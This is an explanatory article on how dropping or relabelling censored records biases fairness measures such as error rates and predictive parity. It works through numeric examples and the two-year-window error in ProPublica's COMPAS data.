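# Dropping censored records from fairness evaluations

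## What censored records are and how fairness evaluations treat them

A fairness evaluation compares how well a predictive model works for different groups of people. For example, it might test whether a score that courts use to predict re-arrest is wrong more often about Black defendants than about white ones. To count mistakes, the evaluator has to know what happened to each person after the model scored them, but some outcomes are unknown. In a study of re-arrest within two years of release, one man might have left prison 14 months before data collection ended and not been re-arrested by then. His record is censored because it doesn't show whether he was re-arrested in the remaining ten months. The evaluator can drop him, count him as not re-arrested, or look for a way to use the 14 months that his record does contain. These choices produce different samples and can lead to different conclusions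 about the model.

### Time, event and horizon

The man's record is right-censored. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with times until an event, each record holds a person's features, an observed time T and an event indicator δ. T is the time of the event if δ = 1 and the time observation stopped if δ = 0. The man has T = 14 months and δ = 0. Bradburn, Clark and colleagues (2003) write in *Survival Analysis Part II* that for such people "we know only a lower limit" on the time to the event. We still know that the man did not have the event in months 1 to 14.

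Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, an introduction for cancer researchers, list three causes. The study may close before the event has happened, which is the man's case. The person may drop out of sight, for instance by moving to another state (loss to follow-up). Or a different event may make further follow-up impossible, such as death. That last cause, a competing event, is awkward, because someone who dies in month nine will certainly never be re-arrested, and "unknown" is a strange word for that outcome. How an analyst codes such a person depends on the question. Among the ovarian cancer patients whose histories Clark and colleagues draw as an example, two died of other causes. They count as deaths if the outcome is death from any cause, and as censored if the outcome is death from ovarian cancer. (An outcome can also stay hidden because of a decision,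 as when a judge detains a defendant who then has no chance to be re-arrested.)

Most fairness measures need a yes-or-no label, and to get one the evaluator fixes a horizon h, here 24 months. The label Y then follows from the record:

- Y = 1 if the event happened at or before h.
- Y = 0 if the person was still under observation and event-free at h.
- Y is unknown if observation stopped before h without an event.

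A record can be censored in the survival-analysis sense and still have a known label. CTSpedia, a wiki on clinical research, describes a 24-month study in which one participant joined on the first day and was alive on the last. The analyst has to code that person as censored, because the only codes are "dead" and "censored", even though the person is known to have survived the full 24 months.

A censoring rate is not much use to an evaluator without a stated horizon. Zhang and Weiss (2023), in *Fair Decision-making Under Uncertainty*, use a data set of 432 people released from Maryland prisons, of whom 318 (74%) are censored. Follow-up lasted one year. If everybody was followed for the full year, the evaluator has labels for all 318 at a one-year horizon and for none of them at a two-year horizon.

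### The measures

The definitions below mostly follow *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), which studies COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A person is flagged as high risk when their score S exceeds a cut-off s.

| Measure | Formula for group g |
|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | P(S > s), given Y = 1 and group g |
| False positive rate (FPR) | P(S > s), given Y = 0 and group g |
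| Positive predictive value (PPV) | P(Y = 1), given S > s and group g |
| Calibration | P(Y = 1) = r, given predicted risk r and group g |
| Concordance | correctly ordered pairs ÷ comparable pairs, for group g |

An evaluator computes each metric separately by group and looks at the difference. Equal positive predictive value (PPV) across groups is called predictive parity. Chouldechova uses a slightly different form of calibration, in which people with the same score should have the same event rate whatever their group. This form suits COMPAS because its scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities.

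Concordance uses times instead of labels. It is the share of comparable pairs in which the person who had the event sooner also had the higher predicted risk. A pair is comparable when the shorter of the two times ends in an observed event. The man with 14 clean months is comparable with a woman re-arrested in month 6, because her re-arrest certainly came first. He is not comparable with a woman re-arrested in month 20, because he may have been re-arrested in month 15 or never. Concordance can therefore make some use of a record that has no label, which the other four measures cannot do on their own.

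The event rate in the sample, p, links TPR, FPR and PPV to one another. Chouldechova shows that

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

In her data p is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so at any cut-off where PPV is equal, the groups must differ in FPR, TPR or both. TPR and FPR do not in themselves depend on p, since each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. But the formula implies that if a way of handling censored records changes p, at least one of TPR, FPR and PPV must change too.

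### Why outcomes are missing

Statisticians classify missing outcomes by what the missingness is related to. Outcomes are missing completely at random if the missingness is related to nothing about the person, as when a clerk loses every tenth file. They are missing at random given the recorded variables if, among people with the same recorded values, those who disappear from the study have the same event rate as those who stay. Younger people may disappear more often, for example, as long as age is recorded. Outcomes are missing not at random if the event rates differ even among people with the same recorded values. The corresponding term in survival analysis is informative censoring, and Clark and colleagues give the example of a patient who leaves a drug trial because he is getting worse. They write that standard survival methods are not valid in that situation, although the bias is likely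 to be very small when few people are lost.

The recorded data cannot show whether outcomes are missing not at random, because checking this would require the missing outcomes. *Problems in dealing with missing data and informative censoring in clinical trials* gives the usual advice, which is to report the reasons for dropout and the proportion of participants who dropped out of each treatment group, and then to repeat the analysis under different assumptions.

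Even when the length of follow-up is random, labels are not missing at random. Suppose a study has 200 people, all with the same risk: 30% will be re-arrested within 14 months and another 10% between months 14 and 24. Half left prison 24 months before the study closed and half left 14 months before, and their release dates are unrelated to risk. Among the first hundred, the evaluator sees 40 people with a re-arrest and 60 without. Among the second hundred, the evaluator sees 30 people with a re-arrest and 70 who had not been re-arrested by month 14 and whose 24-month outcome is unknown.

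The evaluator knows the outcome of 70 of the 80 people who will have the event within two years, but only 60 of the 120 who will not. The other outcomes are missing because the study closed, which had nothing to do with anyone's risk. The known share differs because a follow-up shorter than two years can reveal an early event but can't show that someone reached two years without one.

### What evaluators do with the records

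The same 200 people show what the common treatments do. The true two-year event rate is 40%.

Dropping the censored records in a fairness evaluation usually means keeping only the known-outcome sample. That sample has 130 people, 70 of whom had the event, so the evaluator measures a rate of 54%.

In survival analysis, the same phrase can also mean removing every record with δ = 0. That leaves only the 70 people who had the event, so the event rate is 100% and there are no negatives from which to compute a false positive rate.

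Another option is to count censored people as event-free. All 200 people stay in the data, but ten of the 70 censored people get the wrong label, and the measured rate falls to 35%. This often happens in medicine without anyone choosing it. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) describes an emergency room where a clinician decides whom to test for a condition. The recorded label is the true label multiplied by 1 if the patient was tested and 0 if not, so every untested patient is recorded as healthy.

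Finally, an evaluator can keep everyone, discard the follow-up times and use δ as the label. If nobody stays under observation past the horizon, this is the same as counting censored people as event-free. Otherwise the label is less well defined, because a re-arrest in year four counts as an event and 14 clean months count the same as five clean years. Clark and colleagues give an example from a lung cancer trial, in which the cancer came back in 70 of 86 patients who had radiotherapy alone (81%) and in 54 of 78 who also had chemotherapy (69%). They call these percentages potentially misleading for leaving out how long patients were in remission first. The difference in median time to relapse was much more striking, at 232 days in the first group and 402 in the second.

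Evaluators can avoid these problems by using the Kaplan–Meier method, which Clark and colleagues explain in the same article. It counts each person for as long as they are under observation and event-free. In the example, 140 of 200 people get through the first 14 months, which is 70%. Of the 70 still under observation after that, 60 get through to month 24, which is about 86%. Multiplying the two gives 60% event-free, and so the correct event rate of 40%. The method works here because the 70 people who left observation at month 14 had the same prospects as the 70 who stayed, but it would fail if the censoring were informative.

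Statisticians have many methods for handling censored data. *Handling Censoring and Censored Data in Survival Analysis* (Turkson, Ayiah-Mensah and colleagues, 2021) reviews the literature since the late 1950s and identifies four main approaches: analysing only complete data, imputing the missing values, reducing the times to a yes-or-no variable, and using the partial information directly through likelihood methods. It also lists about a dozen others, and concludes that information about a person should not be discarded just because it is incomplete.

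### Where the claim about dropping records comes from

The claim that dropping censored records distorts fairness evaluations comes largely from one group of researchers. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2023) give the most definite version in *Individual Fairness Guarantee in Learning with Censorship*. They write that existing fairness studies either drop observations with uncertain labels or omit the censoring information, and that removing those observations "would bias the results towards the individuals with known class labels".

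Earlier versions of the objection were narrower and more cautious. In the paper with the Maryland data, first presented in 2021, Zhang and Weiss objected to a single work on fair survival models, by Keya and colleagues, because its fairness definitions left out the censoring information, which they said "could introduce substantial bias". *Longitudinal Fairness with Censorship* (Zhang and Weiss, 2022) repeated the objection and cited Clark and colleagues for the point that censored information cannot simply be ignored. By 2023 the wording had changed from "could" to "would", and the objection covered most of the field. The experiments in these papers compare ways of training a model on censored data, so they do not test how dropping censored records affects an evaluation.

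In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues accuse three papers of dropping uncertain labels: one by Chouldechova, one by Du and colleagues on building prior knowledge into neural networks, and a survey of fairness on graph data with Zhang himself as lead author. A later version replaces the survey with Zhao and Chen's *Rank-Based Multi-task Learning for Fair Regression* (2020). In both versions, they accuse three other papers, one of them partly Zhang's own, of omitting the censoring information.

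The accusation fits Chouldechova only loosely. Her 6,150 defendants all have a two-year outcome, so she did evaluate COMPAS on people with known labels. But she took the data from the news organisation ProPublica and applied its filter, so ProPublica first chose whom to leave out. She also did not remove everyone with δ = 0, which is how Zhang and colleagues define an uncertain label. By her figures, a little over half of the defendants had no new offence within two years, which would be very unlikely if she had kept only people with an observed event.

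The claim that fairness evaluations drop censored records does not seem to fit Zhao and Chen. Their real datasets cover crime in Chicago census tracts, incomes in US counties, wine quality and student performance. None of these is a time until an event, and the description of the data mentions no censored outcomes.

The cited support is also weak. The first version cites an earlier paper by Zhang and Weiss and an introduction by Clark and colleagues. The introduction explains well why censored data need special methods, but it doesn't drop the censored records to see what changes, and it doesn't discuss predictive models or fairness. The later version cites Turkson and colleagues, who say that mishandling censoring can bias results and reduce statistical power, but they are writing about survival analysis in general. Judging by their titles, the other two works it cites are about generating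 dynamic graphs and classifying clouds in satellite data.

The claim could still be true despite its poor support, and it is easier to judge in two parts. The first part is about who is in the sample. If an evaluator removes everyone without a known label, the results describe only the people with known labels, almost by definition. More usefully, the 200-person example shows that the remaining sample contains too many people who had the event. This follows from counting, so it needs no citation.

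The other part concerns the measured gap between groups, which is what a fairness evaluation is for. Dropping censored records does not necessarily distort this gap. If two groups both look like the 200 people above, dropping the censored records raises the event rate in each from 40% to 54%. Both rates are wrong, but the difference between them is still zero. Now suppose that 150 people in one group, instead of 100, left prison only 14 months before the study closed. That group then has 95 people with known outcomes, and 65 of them had the event, a rate of 68%. The evaluator now finds a gap of 14 percentage points, even though people in the two groups behave identically.

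Clark and colleagues warn of a similar problem. They write that unequal follow-up between groups "may bias the analysis" and that researchers should investigate such disparities between the arms of a trial or the subgroups of a cohort. But they don't estimate the size of the bias, and an event rate is not itself a fairness measure.

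## What dropping records does to each fairness measure

Unequal follow-up can make two identical groups appear to have different event rates. We can work out its effect on fairness measures one group at a time, using K to mean that the evaluator knows a person's outcome at the horizon. An evaluator who drops censored records computes each measure only among people for whom K holds, but treats the result as true of the whole group.

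Excluding censored people or treating them as event-free biases some fairness measures but can leave others unbiased. Which measures are affected depends on why the outcomes are unknown. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), which proposes a fairness measure based on concordance, warns more generally that both practices will lead to "significant biases".

### One factor for each measure

Suppose 100 people in a group have the event and the model flagged 70 of them, a true positive rate (TPR) of 70%. The evaluator knows the outcome of 63 of the 70 flagged people (90%), but of only 15 of the other 30 (50%). After the evaluator drops the 22 people with unknown outcomes, the measured TPR is 63/78, or 81%. This is too high because flagged people with the event were more likely to stay in the sample than people with the event overall (90% against 78%). Multiplying the true 70% by 90/78 gives the measured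 81%.

The other measures work the same way. Within any one group, Bayes' rule gives:

- Measured TPR = TPR × P(K | flagged, event) / P(K | event)
- Measured FPR = FPR × P(K | flagged, no event) / P(K | no event)
- Measured PPV = PPV × P(K | flagged, event) / P(K | flagged)

Here P(K | flagged, event) is the proportion of flagged people with the event for whom the evaluator knows the outcome. The formula for calibration is the same as the one for PPV, with "people who have score r" in place of "flagged".

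PPV is easier to follow as odds, PPV / (1 − PPV). Dropping records multiplies those odds by P(K | flagged, event) / P(K | flagged, no event). If the evaluator knows the outcome twice as often for flagged people who had the event as for flagged people who didn't, the odds double.

Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, use causal graphs to reach the same condition for error rates. A TPR or FPR computed from the available rows is correct only if, among people in the same group with the same outcome, the model's prediction is unrelated to whether the row is available. Otherwise the rate stays wrong however much data the evaluator collects. They call this result "neither surprising nor technically challenging", but say designers of fairness algorithms often ignore it.

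If K is unrelated to anything about a person, every factor is 1. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2026) studies this case in an audit where experts label a small random selection of medical records, because labelling is slow and expensive. Leaving out the unlabelled records then only makes the estimates less precise. The loss of precision can still be large. Gao and Gronsbell cut the variance by about half in two real audits by estimating the missing outcomes.

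### When K depends only on the outcome

Suppose the evaluator knows the outcome of 80% of people who have the event and 50% of people who don't, whatever their scores. P(K | flagged, event) and P(K | event) are both 80%, so the factor for TPR is 1. The factor for FPR is also 1, because P(K | flagged, no event) and P(K | no event) are both 50%. Dropping the records with unknown outcomes therefore changes neither error rate, even though it removes a large part of the sample and a larger share of people without the event than with it.

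Dropping censored records multiplies the odds of PPV by 80/50 = 1.6, so a true PPV of 60% (odds of 1.5) becomes 71% (odds of 2.4). It also distorts calibration at every score. If 10% of the people with a predicted risk of 10% have the event, the evaluator will measure about 15% and wrongly conclude that the model underestimates risk.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove these results for a mathematically equivalent situation. They imagine a hospital that checks a model for equal error rates, after which the disease becomes more common in one group. Within that group, sick and healthy people each look the same as before. Deleting records at a rate that depends only on the outcome likewise changes only the event rate p. Asiaee and Aryan show that TPR and FPR stay fixed, and so does any fairness criterion built only on them. Chouldechova's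 formula then implies that PPV changes whenever p does, unless the model makes no false positives. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) gives the same invariance for equalized odds, the requirement that groups have equal TPRs and equal FPRs.

### When K depends only on the score

Suppose the evaluator knows the outcome more often for people with high scores, but among people with the same score, the outcome itself doesn't affect whether it is known. Dropping the records with unknown outcomes can then leave PPV and calibration unchanged while changing the false positive and false negative rates. Medical researchers call this verification bias, because it arises when doctors verify a diagnosis more often in patients who test positive.

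*An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an algorithm that looks for a disease in health records. The algorithm flags 100 of 1,100 patients. Reviewers then read the charts of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged patients, and find the disease in 49 of the flagged patients and 3 of the unflagged ones. The PPV of 98% is valid because the 50 flagged patients represent all 100.

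But the TPR in the reviewed sample is 49/52, or 94%. In the full population, at the same rates, 98 flagged and 60 unflagged patients have the disease, so the TPR is really 98/158, or 62%. The reviewers read half of the flagged charts and only 5% of the others, so most of the cases that the algorithm missed never entered the sample. The FPR moves too, from 0.2% to 2.1%. The event rate is 52% in the sample and 158/1,100, or 14%, in the population. (The article prints 9.1%, but that is the share of patients flagged.)

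The same thing happens when doctors and patients decide who gets a test. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes a hypothetical cancer screening programme in which 75 of 100 patients with abnormal scans have a biopsy, but only 40 of 400 with normal scans do. The biopsies find cancer in 50 of the 75 and 5 of the 40, so the TPR among patients who had a biopsy is 50/55, or 91%. If these patients are typical of everyone with the same scan result, the true TPR is about 57%. That estimate is also uncertain, because it scales five cancers up to 50.

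Dropping records can bias PPV even when it leaves calibration unchanged. Suppose the model flags 100 people who score 8 and 100 who score 10, with event rates of 50% and 80%. The PPV is 65%. The evaluator knows the outcome of everyone who scored 10 but of only a random half of those who scored 8. The event rate at each score is still correct, so calibration is unaffected. But people who scored 10 now make up two thirds of the flagged sample, which raises the measured PPV to 70%. The measured PPV is guaranteed to be correct only when K depends on whether the model flagged someone and not on how high the score was.

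In the extreme case, the decision under evaluation also determines whose outcome becomes known. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, consider a lender that learns whether applicants can repay only if it accepts them. The TPR is then the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender accepts. Among accepted applicants, it is 100% in every group by definition, so the gap between groups is always zero. Valdrighi and colleagues prove more generally that, for this measure and two others, a zero gap among accepted people does not imply a zero gap in the population.

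### When K depends on both

Whether a record is censored can also depend on the score and the outcome together, and then all the measures can be wrong. For instance, if very sick patients tend to leave a study early, the evaluator keeps those who had the event before leaving and drops the rest.

Reps, Rijnbeek and colleagues (2021) simulated this in *An empirical analysis of dealing with patients who are lost to follow-up*. They used data on 86,360 American patients treated for depression to predict nausea within three years. About 60% of the patients lacked three years of follow-up, so the researchers filled in the missing outcomes with a prediction model to get a complete dataset. They kept a quarter of this dataset complete as a test set. In the rest, they cut follow-up short, either for random patients or for those with the most serious other illnesses.

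One of their strategies was to drop only the patients who left without the event, which produces the known-outcome sample. They judged the models by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the event above a random patient without it. When the sickest half of patients had shortened follow-up, the model trained on the known-outcome sample had an AUC of 0.84 in that sample but 0.61 in the complete test set. The slight advantage models usually have on their training data doesn't explain the difference, because a model trained on everyone, with censored patients counted as event-free, scored 0.69 in training and 0.68 in the test set.

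The model looked better than it was on the known-outcome sample because sick patients often stayed in that sample only if they had nausea, which made being sick look like a strong predictor of nausea. When Reps and colleagues shortened follow-up for a random half of patients instead, the two AUCs were 0.72 and 0.69. Models trained on the known-outcome sample also substantially overestimated risk when many patients had shortened follow-up, while models that counted censored patients as event-free slightly underestimated it.

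Reps and colleagues also tried the strategies on 21 real prediction problems. With a one-year horizon, the choice of strategy made little difference for most outcomes. With a three-year horizon, which leaves more people censored, models trained only on people with known outcomes did consistently worse when tested on everyone. The study shows how dropping records can distort a measure, but it doesn't compare demographic groups, so it doesn't show the effect on a fairness gap.

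### Random censoring and early events

Even when censoring is unrelated to risk, dropping censored records leaves too many people with events in the known-outcome sample, as the example of 200 people showed. The sample is therefore not random like Gao and Gronsbell's. Someone whose event comes at time t has a known outcome with probability G(t), the chance of still being under observation at that time, while the probability for someone without the event by the horizon h is G(h). Because G(t) cannot rise over time, early events are the most over-represented. Prince, Bommert and colleagues (2025) note in *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* that excluding censored people therefore makes survival look worse than it is.

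In this case, if censoring is also unrelated to the score, the formulas give a definite result for each measure:

- FPR is correct, because everyone without the event has the same chance G(h) of staying in the sample.
- PPV can only be correct or too high, because flagged people with the event are at least as likely to stay as flagged people without it.
- TPR shifts towards the rate for early events. It is correct if the model catches early and late events equally well.

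Dropping records can change the TPR even though K doesn't depend directly on the score. K depends on when the event happens, and a model may be more likely to flag someone who will be re-arrested next month than someone who will be re-arrested in two years.

### Two groups with identical outcomes

Groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and the same things happen to both:

| Outcome | People in each group | Flagged |
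|---|---|---|
| Early event | 150 | 120 |
| Late event | 150 | 90 |
| No event | 700 | 140 |

Both groups therefore have an event rate of 30%, a TPR of 210/300 = 0.70, an FPR of 140/700 = 0.20 and a PPV of 210/350 = 0.60. A fair evaluation would show no gap in any of them.

The evaluator follows everyone in A to the horizon. In B, the evaluator knows the outcome of 90% of people with early events, 70% of those with late events and 50% of those with no event, regardless of their scores. Random censoring produces the same order, from most to least often known. The known-outcome sample from B has 135 early events, 105 late events and 350 non-events, 590 in all. The model flagged 108, 63 and 70 of them, respectively. The other 410 people in B are censored, and 60 of them have the event.

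| Measure | True value in A and B | B, censored records dropped | B, censored people counted as event-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate | 0.30 | 240/590 = 0.41 | 240/1,000 = 0.24 |
| TPR | 0.70 | 171/240 = 0.71 | 171/240 = 0.71 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 70/350 = 0.20 | 179/760 = 0.24 |
| PPV | 0.60 | 171/241 = 0.71 | 171/350 = 0.49 |
| Event rate among unflagged people | 0.14 | 69/349 = 0.20 | 69/650 = 0.11 |

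If an evaluator drops the censored records, a comparison of error rates will still be nearly right. FPR is equal in the two groups, and TPR differs by about one percentage point because the model flagged 80% of early events but only 60% of late ones. But a comparison of PPV will show an 11-point gap that does not exist, and the evaluator may report that the model's warnings are less reliable for group A.

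Counting the censored people as event-free also produces a false 11-point gap in PPV, but in the other direction, so the warnings seem less reliable for group B. Both evaluators used the same records, and neither made an arithmetic mistake.

The change of sign is not peculiar to these numbers. Counting people as event-free can only lower PPV, because it leaves the number of flagged people alone and turns some of their events into non-events. Dropping them raises PPV under random censoring, because it removes non-events more often than events. So whichever group has more censored records will tend to look better by one method and worse by the other. (Weighting the known outcomes can recover the true values here.)

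Dropping censored records and counting them as event-free give the same TPR, since both calculate it from the 240 people whose event the evaluator saw. The FPRs differ because the model flagged 39 of the 60 people with unseen events, and counting those 39 as event-free turns correct warnings into false positives.

Estimates of calibration also err in both directions. Suppose the model predicts a risk of 60% for everyone it flags and 14% for everyone else, and these predictions are correct in both groups. Dropping the censored records makes B's measured event rates 71% and 20%, so the model seems to underestimate B's risk. Counting the censored people as event-free makes the measured rates 49% and 11%, so the model seems to overestimate B's risk.

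### When a gap survives wrong levels

If A had the same censoring as B, PPV would be wrong in both groups, but the gap between them would correctly be zero, as it was for event rates in the 200-person example.

When K depends only on the outcome and two groups have the same known shares, dropping records preserves predictive parity. It multiplies the odds of PPV by the same number in each group, so equal PPVs stay equal. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a model can satisfy predictive parity at two different sets of event rates only if the groups have the same ratio of TPR to FPR, or if the change in event rates meets a specific equation. They treat meeting it by coincidence as practically impossible, but when K depends only on the outcome and the known shares match, the change caused by dropping records meets it automatically.

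Dropping records can change the size of a real gap between two groups, even when it affects both groups equally. In group B, dropping records multiplied the odds of PPV by 1.63. If that happens in two groups with PPVs of 60% and 40%, the evaluator measures 71% and 52%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 19. With PPVs of 20% and 10%, the evaluator measures 29% and 15%, and the gap grows from 10 points to 14. The ratio between the groups' odds stays the same in both cases. For TPR and FPR, multiplying both groups' rates by the same factor preserves their ratio but changes their difference by that factor. Most fairness evaluations report differences, so identical censoring can change their results.

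Identical follow-up does not guarantee a shared factor either. Suppose 240 of the 300 events in one group come early, but only 60 of the 300 in another, and the model flags 70% of events, early or late, and 20% of non-events. The true PPV is 60% in both groups. If both have B's known shares of 90% for early events, 70% for late events and 50% for non-events, dropping the censored records gives a PPV of 72% for the group with mostly early events and 69% for the other. The false gap is only three points, but the evaluator would have no reason to suspect it, because the follow-up was the same.

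Valdrighi and colleagues show that, for any method that fills in missing outcomes, the error in a group's event rate is the share of people with missing outcomes times the average error in the values filled in. Counting censored people as event-free means filling in zero for all of them. In B, 41% of people are censored and 14.6% of those have the event, so the measured rate is six points too low. The gap between two groups is correct when this product is the same in both. A group with 10% of its records censored would have the same error as B if 60% of those censored people had the event. Equal censoring rates are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct gap in event rates.

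### How much the gap moves in real data

Few published experiments measure how dropping records changes a fairness gap, and the closest ones study other kinds of missing data. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) compares complete and incomplete rows in fairness datasets and finds a smaller gap between groups among the incomplete rows in all six cases it examines. Dropping those rows can still have little effect if there are few of them. In the Adult dataset, which records who earns over $50,000, the gap between white people and others is 3.6 points among incomplete rows and 10.4 among complete ones. Only 7.4% of rows are incomplete, so dropping them raises the overall gap from 10.1 points to 10.4.

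Goel and colleagues found larger changes when they trained several fairness algorithms on data with missing rows. With an algorithm that equalises false positive rates (FPRs), the groups' FPRs on the Adult data were 0.7 points apart in the incomplete training data and 7.3 points apart in the test data. On the COMPAS data, the gap rose from 0.2 points to 6.1. An evaluator using only the incomplete data would have judged the models almost perfectly fair by this measure. Some of the difference could be overfitting, though, since a fairness constraint usually holds better on the training data.

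Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, evaluated the same scoring models twice, on all test applicants and on the funded ones alone. To have an outcome for every applicant, they simulated who got a loan and who would default, using models fitted to 7,414 personal loan applications at an Australian bank, which had funded 45% of them. Evaluating only funded applicants understated the gap in average predicted risk between disadvantaged areas and other areas for every model. It also made some models look more accurate than they were.

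The evaluator could have avoided the error in that gap by including every applicant, without any statistical correction. Average predicted risk depends on the model's scores, not on what happened to the applicants, so no one needs to be dropped. The same is true of demographic parity, which compares the share of each group that the model flags.

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, also found demographic parity to be the most robust measure. They trained models on 14 common fairness datasets, 85% of which have selection bias, and calculated the worst true value each measure could have as the unobserved share of the population grew. Predictive parity was the most fragile, and the false positive and false negative rates fell in between.

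Groups A and B give the same order, but that order is not a general rule for dropped records. Fawkes and colleagues averaged worst cases across datasets, and an evaluator with a particular dataset may know more about why outcomes are missing than a worst case assumes. In Bhasin and colleagues' chart review, PPV stayed accurate, while the TPR was off by 32 points.

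## Choosing whom to include, and the error in ProPublica's COMPAS data

ProPublica's COMPAS dataset, one of the most widely used in fairness research, leaves out censored records and so contains too high a proportion of people who were re-arrested. In 2016 ProPublica tested COMPAS on defendants in Broward County, Florida, which mainly uses the score to decide whether to release people before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a medium or high score (5 or more out of 10) as a prediction of re-arrest. By that standard, COMPAS had wrongly flagged 45% of the Black defendants who were not re-arrested within two years, and 23% of the white ones. It had missed 28% of the Black defendants who were re-arrested, and 48% of the white ones.

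Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS and later renamed itself equivant, analysed the same data and rejected the charge of racial bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* argues that the scores satisfy predictive parity. By ProPublica's count, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants had a new arrest. The two sides used different measures, and Chouldechova's formula shows why a score can do well on one and badly on the other when event rates differ. Neither side seems to have noticed the error in the data.

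### A rule that depends on the outcome

ProPublica obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 and collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have two years of follow-up. ProPublica wrote that it removed people "for whom we had less than two years of recidivism information", which left 7,214 defendants.

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Matias Barenstein (2019) checked when those 7,214 people were screened with COMPAS. He found that 998 of them were screened after 1 April 2014, and that all 998 had a new arrest. ProPublica had kept a person if it had observed them for at least two years *or* if they were re-arrested within two years.

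This rule produces exactly the known-outcome sample. For example, among defendants screened on 1 October 2014, 18 months before the records end, it keeps a woman with a new arrest in month three and drops a man with no new arrest in that time. Everyone in the file who was screened that day must therefore have a new arrest.

Barenstein compares the two-year file with a fuller one of 10,331 people, from which ProPublica had not yet removed anyone for short follow-up. The two-year file leaves out 3,117 of them. Of these, 3,115 had no recorded re-arrest, and the other two had no valid score category. In the two-year file, the share of people with a new arrest within two years is between 35% and 38% for every quarter of screening up to March 2014. It is then 99% in the next quarter and 100% in the last two.

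The two-year re-arrest rate in the full file is 45.1% (3,251 of 7,214). Barenstein corrects it to 36.2% (2,253 of 6,216) by removing the 998 people screened after 1 April 2014.

Barenstein calls this a data processing mistake, though he says ProPublica may have intended the rule, in which case the mistake was conceptual. The data include these 998 people, who had a new arrest within two years, but leave out the people screened alongside them who did not. The mistake is easy to make because the labels of the 998 are correct, and throwing away correct labels looks wasteful.

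### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

An analyst can also estimate the two-year rate without leaving out the 3,115 people. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which the 200-person example used in a simplified form, works through the follow-up period one event time at a time. At each time tᵢ when somebody has the event, the analyst counts the people who have it then, dᵢ, and the people who were under observation and event-free just before, nᵢ. The estimated share of people still event-free at time t is the product

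S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), taken over all event times tᵢ up to t,

and the estimated event rate is 1 − S(t). The man with 18 clean months counts in every nᵢ up to month 18 and in none after that.

In the fuller data, Barenstein gets a two-year rate of 34.2% this way. Counting every censored person as event-free would give about 31.5% (3,251 of 10,331), which is too low but much closer than ProPublica's 45.1%.

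The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 36.8% in the corrected file and 45.9% in ProPublica's, so the method can't correct the estimate once the censored people have been removed from the file. If nobody leaves observation before the horizon without an event, nᵢ shrinks only when people have events, and the product reduces to the share of people without an event.

ProPublica knew about censoring and handled it properly elsewhere in the same article. It fitted a Cox model, a regression for the time until an event, to 10,314 defendants. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* explains that this part of the analysis could "justifiably include cases where we did not have a full two-year window". ProPublica also used Kaplan–Meier estimates to compare men and women, and found that 61.2% of high-risk men and 47.5% of high-risk women had a new arrest within two years. The mistake affected the error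 rates and predictive values by race, the part of the work that became famous.

### The race comparison before and after

Barenstein prints the counts for Black and white defendants in both files. Subtracting one set from the other shows who the extra people were:

| Outcome and screening date | Black, flagged | Black, not flagged | White, flagged | White, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest within two years | 805 | 990 | 349 | 1,139 |
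| New arrest, screened by 1 April 2014 | 969 | 375 | 330 | 314 |
| New arrest, screened later | 400 | 157 | 175 | 147 |

ProPublica's file contains all three rows, and the corrected file contains the first two. The rates and gaps below are calculated from these counts. The gaps are in percentage points and use unrounded rates. The false negative rate is the share of re-arrested people whom COMPAS did not flag, or one minus the TPR.

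| Measure | ProPublica's file, Black / white | Gap | Corrected file, Black / white | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate | 51.4% / 39.4% | 12.1 | 42.8% / 30.2% | 12.6 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% / 23.5% | 21.4 | 44.8% / 23.5% | 21.4 |
| False negative rate | 28.0% / 47.7% | 19.7 | 27.9% / 48.8% | 20.9 |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% / 59.1% | 3.8 | 54.6% / 48.6% | 6.0 |
| Accuracy | 63.8% / 67.0% | 3.2 | 62.4% / 68.9% | 6.5 |

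The correction could not have changed the false positive rate, because it removes nobody who went two years without a new arrest. The unchanged rate is therefore no evidence that the original figure was right. Including the people missing from both files might change it. There is still good reason to trust the rate, because most of those people are missing due to their screening date, which probably had little to do with their scores.

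The correction removes almost a third of the re-arrested people used to calculate the false negative rate, so the rate could have changed. It stayed nearly the same because COMPAS had flagged about the same share of the re-arrested people who were screened late (62%) as of the other re-arrested people (63%). ProPublica followed the late-screened group for only 15 to 24 months, so the re-arrests it recorded among them came relatively early. COMPAS seems to flag people re-arrested early and people re-arrested late at about the same rate, which is necessary for the TPR to stay the same under this kind of selection.

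The gap in false negative rates grew by 1.1 points, mostly because of the white defendants. COMPAS had flagged 54% of the 322 late-screened white defendants in the file and 51% of the 644 other re-arrested white defendants, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

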